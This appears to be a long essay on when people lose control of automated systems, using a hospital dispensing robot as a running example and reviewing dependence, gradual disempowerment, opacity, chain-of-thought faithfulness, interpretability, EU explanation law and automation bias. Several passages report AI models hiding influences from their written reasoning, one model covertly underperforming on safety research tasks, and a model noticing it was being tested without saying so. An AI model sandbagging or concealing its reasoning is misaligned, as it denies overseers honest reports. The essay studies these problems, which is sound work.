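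In either case, the endoscopists could still do the job. If the Polish figures are right, without the software they would find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than they did before it was introduced. That is a serious loss, but it would not force a hospital to keep using the software.

### When institutions stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors extended the worry about dependence to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument needs no robot to rebel or malfunction, and it runs roughly as follows:

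1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests to some extent, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
3. Systems that need people less will respond to them less.
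4. Losses in one system weaken people's hold on the others. Companies that earn their money without workers can use it to influence laws, for instance, and culture shapes what voters ask for.
5. People could eventually lose so much influence that they can't get it back, and might then lose the resources they need to live.

Clarke's third condition is about people who can't do without a machine. Kulveit and his co-authors add that institutions may stop needing people. People would then lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, since a strike, for example, has little effect on a company with no staff.

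Supporters of the third premise often point to states that depend on oil income. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, argues that these governments have less reason to look after citizens because they don't need their taxes. It recommends introducing the AI tax before AI puts other governments in the same position. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy with generous public services. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Pensioners are another difficulty for the premise, since they do little paid work but still have a lot of political influence. They have that influence because elections still decide who governs, though, and the fourth premise is that this could change too.

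*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes how the process could start before AI replaces anyone. Teams of people and AI may produce work that fits people's values less well than what people would produce alone. If those teams are also more efficient, their work will prevail over work done by people alone.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the scenario is about a tenth as likely as a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It adds that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be good, and that people might deal with the problems as they emerge. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that the scenario's social mechanisms are underdeveloped, and a commenter on the authors' post asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

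The request for detail is fair, because the five premises don't include a rate at which influence falls or a point at which it becomes too late, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against them. The suggestion that people can respond later is less convincing, because stopping gets harder as dependence grows. A company that gave up AI while its rivals kept it could go out of business, even if all of them would be better off stopping together. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly argues that governments would find it much harder to coordinate a halt to the use of AI than a pause in its development.

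### Harmless dependence

People already depend on many technologies that don't control them. Few city dwellers, for example, could find clean water if the pumps stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that dependence need not lead to disempowerment. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to restore it.

Water pumps meet neither requirement. Engineers understand them, can repair or replace one while the others run, and soon find out if the water stops. The people who drink the water can't do without the system, but someone accountable to them can change what it does. Clarke's third condition therefore isn't sufficient for losing control. The hospital manager who can't switch off the dispensing robot might still be able to direct it by correcting its doses while it runs, but she is in serious trouble if she can't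 do that either.

Having a spare also makes it safer to depend on a machine, as long as the two don't fail for the same reason. If each of two computers fails in one hour out of 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. If they run the same faulty software, they may fail together, and the second computer adds almost no protection.

The comparison with water pumps is least reassuring for machines that make judgements. People notice when a tap runs dry, but they may not notice for months that a robot is giving slightly wrong doses, and by then the pharmacists who would have spotted the error may have left.

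### Drills and manual modes

Organisations can limit the disruption of stopping a machine by practising the task without it. Keeping up rarely used skills is an old problem. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, mentions soldiers who must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. Some skills need little upkeep. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who had learned to hold a model plane steady were worse at it after a break of one or two years, but they recovered in about 15 minutes. A 1971 study found that pilots who had not flown for four months could still handle the controls well but had become much worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

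Drills should therefore include surprises and focus on working out what is happening. In Casner's study, pilots who said they sometimes practised handling odd instrument readings in regular training did no better than the others when their instruments failed. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse the same few failures. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that the US aviation regulator advises airlines to give pilots more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. *Flying the Needles* suggests having long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes so that they land more often.

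A manual mode is useful only if it works in the conditions where people need it. For example, testing the 737 MAX's hand wheel only in slow flight would not have shown how hard it was to turn at high speed.

Even a disappointing drill gives an operator a better idea of what would happen if the robot were switched off. Suppose the hospital reopens its manual pharmacy for one afternoon a month and finds that the staff can fill 150 of the 400 prescriptions. They still can't replace the robot, but the manager now knows how many patients she could supply without it. She can decide in advance which patients to supply and arrange for another hospital to supply the rest. The next time she suspects the robot is making errors, she can switch it off over a much smaller risk than she would have tolerated before.

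## Decisions whose reasons nobody can understand

The hospital manager knows she can do without the dispensing robot for a night, but she still has to know when to switch it off. Suppose a doctor orders a blood thinner and the robot dispenses half the dose, which the pharmacist on duty can override. Overriding the robot could make the patient bleed if it has responded to a danger the doctor missed, but keeping the half dose could let a clot form if the robot is wrong. The pharmacist needs to know why the robot halved the dose. Clarke's fourth condition, no comprehensible rationale, holds when nobody can explain the decision to her in a way she can judge.

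### Four answers to the pharmacist

There are several kinds of true answer to her question, and some of them are no help.

| Kind of answer | What it contains | The halved dose |
|---|---|---|
| Causal trace | every step that produced the decision | a file of 40 million multiplications |
| Explanation | the causes that made the difference | The order came from the kidney ward. |
| Justification | facts that make the decision right, whether or not they influenced it | The patient's kidneys clear the drug at half the normal speed. |
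| Rationale | the reasons that did influence the decision, in a form that a person can judge | The software read the patient's kidney test, estimated that the drug would clear at half speed, and halved the dose to match. |

The explanation and the justification in the table could both be true of the same dose. The robot might halve the dose for everyone on the kidney ward, and this patient might happen to need half. The dose would then be right by luck, and a patient on the ward with healthy kidneys would also get half.

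A rationale has to describe what caused the machine's decision, as an explanation does, and it has to bear on whether the decision is sound, as a justification does. The reason it gives can be a bad one. If the software halved the dose because it read another patient's kidney test by mistake, the pharmacist needs to know that.

### From written procedures to examples

Clarke thinks rationales became harder to obtain as programming changed. He sorts programming methods into generations, according to what people have to write down. Applied to the dispensing robot, the later ones look like this:

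| Generation | What people write down | What the hospital's programmers would write |
|---|---|---|
| Third | a procedure for solving the problem | If the kidney test is below this level, halve the dose. |
| Fourth | the problem, leaving general-purpose code to solve it | Find a dose that keeps the drug's level in the blood within this range. |
| Fifth | knowledge about the subject, usually as rules | Weak kidneys clear this drug slowly. A drug that clears slowly builds up. |
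| Sixth | examples, from which a neural network sets its own weights | 100,000 past orders and the doses that patients received |

The fourth generation removed the stated solution. The fifth removed the stated problem, since its rules describe kidneys and drugs without mentioning any question that the robot has to answer. The sixth removed the description of the subject, leaving only weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network affects the next. Clarke says the nearest thing to a rationale is a statement of how much weight the software gave each factor, and those weights came from obscure rules applied to whatever data somebody supplied. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Clarke argues that this does not describe a neural network, because nobody orders it to take any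 particular logical step.

The sequence is slightly too simple. Clarke himself notes that a long third-generation program can be very hard to explain to a company's executives. He is also doubtful about fifth-generation systems, because a person needs to see which rules the software applied and to what data, and the software may not show this. But Donald Michie, the British AI researcher whose worries Clarke cites, regarded rule-based systems as the best hope for machines that people could understand. His example was Mycin, a medical program that could explain how it had reached a conclusion when a doctor asked.

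### Michie's human window

In *The Creative Computer*, Michie (1984) describes his favourite warning, a chess program that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented in 1977. It used no neural network and played only one ending, defending with a king and rook against a king and queen. Thompson had made a computer work backwards through all of the about four million positions and stored the best move for each in a table.

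The side with the queen should win, and chess masters thought they knew how. Thompson invited two of them, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, to show an audience how to do it. They repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was winning. The program kept moving its rook away from its king, which players learn never to do. When Berliner and Day asked why, the only answer was that the move was in the table.

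Michie asks the reader to imagine two supervisors watching a similar system run a factory or an air traffic network. The system does the equivalent of separating its king and rook, and the supervisors cannot tell whether it has broken down or found something better than they know. They have the authority to intervene but no way to decide whether they should. If Berliner and Day had been supervising Thompson's program, they would probably have overruled its best moves.

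Giving the supervisors more information may not help. A program that searches ahead through possible moves can print out its whole search, but that might include a million positions, which would take nearly 12 days to read at one a second without sleep. Michie adds that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and printouts overwhelmed them. People can understand a machine only when both the amount it stores and the amount it calculates are on a human scale, a narrow range he called the human window. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces the idea to a 1982 work in which Michie based it on the brain's limited capacity to store and compute.

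Michie wanted designers to build machines inside the window even if they performed worse. The program itself had to use concepts that people already have, so a friendly screen on top of an incomprehensible program would not be enough. He also wanted decisions to be refutable, so that a person who saw a bad reason could reject it. But he made an exception for tasks of low or middling complexity, where he thought opacity had done no harm. For example, if a program schedules a job better than a manager could, the manager has little wish to dispute the schedule.

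The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed to beat Thompson's program at first, but he studied the ending for some weeks, tried again, and won just within the 50 moves the rules allowed. His win slightly weakens the case against tables, because people can learn a lot about an opaque machine by watching what it does, if they have time and a safe place to practise.

### Does opacity end control?

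Clarke does not set out the steps behind his claim that control without a rationale is "nominal not real", but the argument seems to be this:

1. To control a decision, a person has to be able to tell when to intervene.
2. To tell when to intervene, the person has to judge the machine's reasons.
3. An opaque machine gives no reasons that a person can judge.
4. So people do not control an opaque machine's decisions, even if they can override them.

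People need to know when to intervene. Suppose the robot halves 100 doses a month and 10 of those are mistakes. A pharmacist who can't tell which 10 are wrong, and overrides 50 of the 100 decisions at random, will on average correct 5 mistakes and spoil 45 good doses. The hospital would go from 10 wrong doses a month to 50, so she would do less harm by never overriding the robot.

She can still limit the robot without understanding its individual decisions. The hospital could forbid it to give more than the doctor's dose or less than half of it, and require it to hold any order for a child until a person has checked it. Because the half dose is within these limits, they don't help her judge whether this patient should get it.

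The claim that the pharmacist must judge the robot's reasons is much weaker, because people can often judge the result instead. The owner who sees a mower cutting seedlings can press stop without knowing its reasons. The pharmacist could look up the kidney test and calculate the dose herself, and if her answer matched the robot's, she wouldn't need to understand the 40 million multiplications it used.

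This works only if somebody can check the result in time. It fails when the harm shows up months later, when checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, or when the machine is better at the task than anyone available to check it. Berliner and Day could see every move that Thompson's program made and still could not tell the good moves from the bad ones. The fourth condition is therefore not enough by itself for people to lose control, but it is enough when they also have no independent way to judge the result before it is too late to change it.

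Opacity also comes in degrees and depends on the observer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person if that person cannot possibly know everything about it that matters for knowledge. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, uses this definition but rejects Humphreys' pessimism about science that depends on neural networks. Ratti argues that scientists' control over their methods lies on a continuum, and that they keep some of it through parts of the work that Humphreys neglected. Similarly, the pharmacist needs to know whether the network used the kidney test, but not everything else that matters about it.

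The hospital could find that out by running the software again with the same patient on a different ward and seeing whether the dose changes. If the software has 30 yes-or-no inputs, changing each one in turn takes only 30 runs and would catch a simple fault. But some inputs may matter only in combination, and 30 inputs can combine in more than a billion ways, so the experiments could miss a more complicated fault.

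### Horses, aspirin and track records

People have ridden horses for thousands of years without knowing how a horse's brain works. But riders know a good deal about what frightens horses and can usually see fear coming in the ears and neck, so they have something like a rationale even without a causal trace. Drugs are a harder case for Clarke. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how lithium treats bipolar disorder.

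In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used such examples to argue that doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why, and that careful testing of a system's accuracy should count for more than an explanation. A plausible explanation can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats often come before sudden death. A trial published in 1991 found that 63 of the 755 patients taking one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

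Clarke concedes that people may come to accept purely empirical methods if these are "well-demonstrated to be more effective" than human decisions or theory-based methods, though he calls the idea contentious.

A track record is good evidence about cases like the ones in it, but it includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and how much it shows depends on its length. If the robot has given 3,000 doses with no serious error, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1 in 1,000 (3 ÷ 3,000). With 400 patients a night, that still allows a serious error every two or three nights. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take 3 million doses without a serious error, or more than 20 years.

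A track record also stops being a guide when circumstances change. Neural networks sometimes learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with the subject. Ratti's example is a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information that somebody accidentally left in the image. Suppose the dispensing robot has learned to halve every dose on the kidney ward, which is right for 95 per cent of the patients there. Then building work forces the hospital to fill half the ward's beds with heart patients whose kidneys are healthy, and the robot is right less than half the time. The manager could not have foreseen this from the robot's record, but could have from the explanation in the table above.

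In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients in American hospitals were likely to die, so that the others could be treated at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program, which expressed its findings as rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that the researchers decided against using the neural network on patients. They could have removed the asthma pattern, but they could not tell what similar patterns the network had learned.

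The rule about asthma would have passed any test on past patients. A doctor could see that it was dangerous just by reading it, because she knew something that was not in the data. A proper trial would also have revealed the problem, as London could reply, but only after asthma patients who were sent home had died.

Another objection to demanding rationales is that people don't reliably have them either. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, none of them mentioned position. A pharmacist who halves a dose may likewise act on a hunch and find the kidney test to justify it afterwards.

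When a doctor explains why she chose a dose, her colleagues can question her and hold her to her answer. If she says that patients with weak kidneys need half doses, they will expect her to halve the dose for the next such patient and can object if she doesn't. Even if she made up the reason, having to follow it gives other people some control over her later decisions. A machine's stated reason gives people that control only if it constrains what the machine does next.

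### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments show that giving people a true explanation often doesn't help. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this on about 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants saw a program's estimates of apartment prices in New York and then made their own. Only some of them could see the program's formula.

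People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the program's output but worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, for example about a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected information overload. Participants who saw no formula may have had more attention left for the apartment's odd layout.

Doctors do not seem to be much better protected. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed the causes correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. The researchers then showed them the output of either a standard AI model or one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. As an explanation, some clinicians also got a chest X-ray with the areas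 that had influenced the model highlighted.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased models could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted the clinicians. Yet the explanations recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Highlighting shows which part of an image a model used, but not how the model got from there to a diagnosis. Without that reasoning, the explanations may have done little to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

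Michie had proposed a stricter test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three grades of machine learning. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and their own performance measurably improves. An explanation that people find clear therefore fails this test if it doesn't help them perform better.

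*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tests this by comparing two groups. Both briefly study examples of a task, and one group also gets the machine's explanation. Everyone then tries new examples without help, and the difference between the groups' average scores is the effect of the explanation. The paper finds that explanations written by language models do not yet teach people the strategy it tested.

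An explanation can even leave people worse off than having none. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues gave people theories that a program had learned and expressed in logic. These people did significantly better than those who taught themselves when the theory stayed within two measurable bounds, which the researchers call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when it did not. This supports Michie's view that there is a window, and his less popular view that designers should sometimes give up performance to stay inside it. A hospital that buys an explainable robot should check that pharmacists who see its explanations catch more wrong doses than pharmacists who don't.

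### Reasons that machines put into words

Many AI models, and some robots and cars, now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Because this reasoning is in ordinary language, it seems to fit within Michie's window. But the pharmacist needs the reasons that produced the dose, and a fluent paragraph about kidneys might only justify it.

Researchers test this by planting an influence and seeing whether the model admits to it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual method:

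1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different one, chosen at random.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning says that the professor's opinion influenced it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. James Chua and Owain Evans (2025), using hints like the professor's, found a rate of 59 per cent for R1 and 7 per cent for a related model that had not been trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, draws the same contrast between the two types of model,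 but concludes from earlier experiments that faithfulness also depends on the task.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A written account has to leave out most of what happens in a network, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. The robot could truthfully report that it used the kidney test but not mention that a note from a senior doctor also pushed it towards half.

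That is a fair defence of the model's honesty, but it reassures the pharmacist less if the senior doctor's note was about someone else. The distinction *Lie to Me* reports between faithfulness and monitorability applies here. Reasoning can look faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits a factor that mattered. When OpenAI framed coding tasks as safety research, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items instead of 16 per cent. Its written reasoning usually did not show a decision to do less, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

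Researchers have also tested a model's stated reasons by cutting them short, inserting mistakes, or rewording them. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is ruined, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

Similar tests on cars have been discouraging. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) studied driving models that write out their reasoning and then plan a path. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route made a large difference. The models had learned to drive mostly from the car's speed and direction, even though the reasoning they wrote about traffic sounded sensible.

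Designers can train a car's stated reasons to agree with its movements. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had improved this agreement by 37 per cent in its driving model Alpamayo-R1. Agreement is useful, since a car that announces a left turn and goes right is faulty, but it does not show that the stated reason caused the movement. Suppose a car writes that it is slowing for a cyclist, and slows. It may be copying the car ahead, which is slowing for the cyclist. A passenger who reads the reason will expect the car to slow for cyclists even when there is no car ahead, and it might not.

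### Looking inside the network

If a model's own account of its reasons is unreliable, researchers can try to read those reasons from its internal activity, a field called interpretability. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains that networks store concepts in combinations of artificial neurons, not in one neuron per concept as researchers had hoped. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread.

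In 2023, researchers began using other AI systems to map these combinations. Early results were good on small models but disappointing on larger ones. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler methods generally worked as well or better.

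Interpretability teams at two leading laboratories have since changed their priorities. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. That team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

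One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a worse guide as models improve. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out an answer silently, people who read its written reasoning may miss the steps that led to it.

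Translating a model's internal activity into text is a more promising method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports training pairs of language models to do this. The first takes a list of numbers recording the activity at one point in the model being studied and writes a description of it. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

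Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used these translations to look for problems and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. They confirmed such findings by other methods because the training rewards accurate recovery of the numbers and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a description could include an invented detail that the second model learns to ignore.

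According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools of this kind, but the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The pharmacist might find a translation like this useful as a second source. If the robot's written reason mentions only the kidney test and the translation mentions the ward, she has grounds to hold the dose and check, though she should not take agreement between them as proof.

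### The legal duty to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires organisations that make certain automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Clarke wrote in 2019 that it was unclear how far this requirement went. The EU Court of Justice settled much of the question on 27 February 2025.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. The firm that made the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, did not tell her enough about how it had done so. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union, such a firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which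 of her personal data it used and how.

Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet this duty, because the algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. In the terms used for the dispensing robot, a causal trace is not sufficient. A plausible justification that the firm thought of afterwards would not be sufficient either, since the duty concerns what the firm actually applied. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A firm could do this even with a neural network, for example by running it again with a higher income.

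A firm that wants to protect trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or the supervisory authority, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law cannot set a general rule denying customers access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The duty covers only some of the decisions robots make. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox. The rule doesn't require anyone to explain why a mower ran over a hedgehog, but it probably covers a robot that halves a patient's dose with no human involved. The rule might still apply if a pharmacist approved every dose, because the court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated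 decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

The right to an explanation mainly helps people challenge a decision a machine has already made. The Austrian customer could wait for the courts because her phone contract would still be worth having afterwards. But a patient may need a blood thinner tonight, so the hospital would have to give the pharmacist the robot's reasons, and time to check them, before the drug reaches the ward.

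## People who could intervene but do not

A hospital could avoid all four of Clarke's conditions and still give a patient the wrong dose. Suppose its dispensing robot recognises prescriptions it was not designed to handle and passes them to a pharmacist who is awake, trained and free to deal with them. The manual pharmacy still works. Every dose appears on the pharmacist's screen with a short, true statement of the robot's reasons, and no dose leaves the pharmacy without her approval.

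A woman who reviews a robot's medication doses has approved every one for eight months, and as far as anyone knows they were all correct. Tonight the robot halves a patient's dose of blood thinner because of a poor kidney test result. The test is 14 months old, and the patient's kidneys have since recovered. The test date is on the screen, but she approves the dose, as she would have done whatever the screen showed.

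The prescription was ordinary, and the robot made a mistake with it. Either the list of conditions is incomplete, or the pharmacist had control of the robot and failed to use that control. We can't tell which from her record of approvals, because someone who carefully checked a reliable robot would also approve nearly everything.

### Complacency and automation bias

The pharmacist may not have read the date because she had stopped checking a robot that had seemed reliable, which would be complacency. Or she may have read the date, thought it odd and assumed that the robot was right. That would be automation bias in the narrow sense of deferring to a machine despite seeing evidence that it is wrong. Printing old dates in red would help with complacency but might do little about automation bias.

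In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency mainly affects people who have other tasks competing for their attention. People watch a machine more closely when they know it is unreliable.

Automation bias can appear even in people whose job is to examine images. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

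| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI product was fictional, and real software may err less often, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a combined analysis of earlier clinical studies in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by a more modest 26 per cent.

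*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a home healthcare robot that contradicted a person's memory. Many participants followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction, whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency.

### Supervising AI agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of people supervising AI agents that write code, because researchers can easily plant a mistake and see who catches it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but did something wrong. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

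Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases where they missed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than required, but often of a kind that could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. A supervisor who is neither complacent nor deferential can therefore still fail because she doesn't know which evidence to look for.

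Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger study with worse results. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user to approve commands one at a time. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one of these commands with a clearly dangerous one. Of 1,053 paid testers, 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

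Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had no work of their own to lose, so people might be more careful on real projects. But Anthropic's figures from ordinary use are consistent with the test results. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no when a question seems worth their time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls it "approval fatigue" when an agent asks so often that its user stops paying attention.

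An agent's explanations don't help people who don't read them. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip or stop reading an agent's displayed reasoning because it takes too much time or attention.

People supervising robots may also wait for an obvious sign of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices watching a robot explore tended to step in when it stopped or made no progress. The dispensing robot gives no such sign when it fills a wrong prescription, because it keeps running smoothly.

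Supervision does sometimes work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate their visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an AI agent, often because they stopped it when it did something unexpected. But they also concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

### Should anyone use a machine that is merely good?

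In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and three co-authors concluded that some machines are too reliable for people to supervise well and not reliable enough to go unsupervised. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine works well most of the time and a person only has to monitor it, the person comes to trust it too much.
2. This happens to experts as well as novices and largely resists training, so organisations have to work around it.
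3. The machine still makes mistakes, and the person will miss many of them.
4. Nobody should therefore use such a machine for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly better at them than people are.

Some invented figures show why a better machine can do more harm:

| The robot's error rate | Share of errors the pharmacist catches | Wrong doses reaching patients, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
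| 2% | 80% | 40 |
| 1% | 10% | 90 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 10 |

Between the first row and the second, the robot's error rate halves, but the number of wrong doses that reach patients more than doubles because the pharmacist has stopped checking. In the third row she catches nothing, but the robot makes so few errors that this hardly affects patients. Zerilli and his co-authors think complacency is harmless with machines this reliable, and give automatic transmission in cars as an example.

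They allow two other arrangements. An organisation can divide a decision into parts, give the machine only the parts it does almost perfectly, and leave people with real work to do. Or it can use a plainly imperfect machine that nobody will trust blindly, if it provides information people lack. Their example is software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, though they urge great caution in using it.

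New Zealand's public accident insurer, which handles about two million claims a year, planned a system in which software could accept simple claims but not decline any. Staff would decide every doubtful claim. A mistaken approval would cost money, but nobody would be denied cover because a tired official had agreed with the software. The hospital could similarly let the robot fill orders exactly as doctors write them, and have a pharmacist work out any dose the robot would otherwise change.

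In Dratsch's experiment, nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and the radiologists still followed many of them. This suggests that people can over-trust a machine even when it is imperfect. They can guard against its unreliability only if they notice it, which is hard when nobody tells them which suggestions were wrong.

### What makes people look again

The claim that over-trust largely resists training may be too strong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. The cadets judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, saw advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

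When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent. The cadets' training in AI and military decisions may explain the difference, but people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though some of those people may have been confident in their own answer rather than suspicious of the AI.

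A trial described by NEJM Clinician is less encouraging. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, but those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with planted errors reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those whose version had none. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect of the errors without eliminating it.

Making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Everyone in Kahn and colleagues' experiment had to do it, which may be one reason so few followed wrong advice. But people don't enjoy it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. It also takes time, and a pharmacist who calculated all 400 doses herself would have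 little need for the robot's answers.

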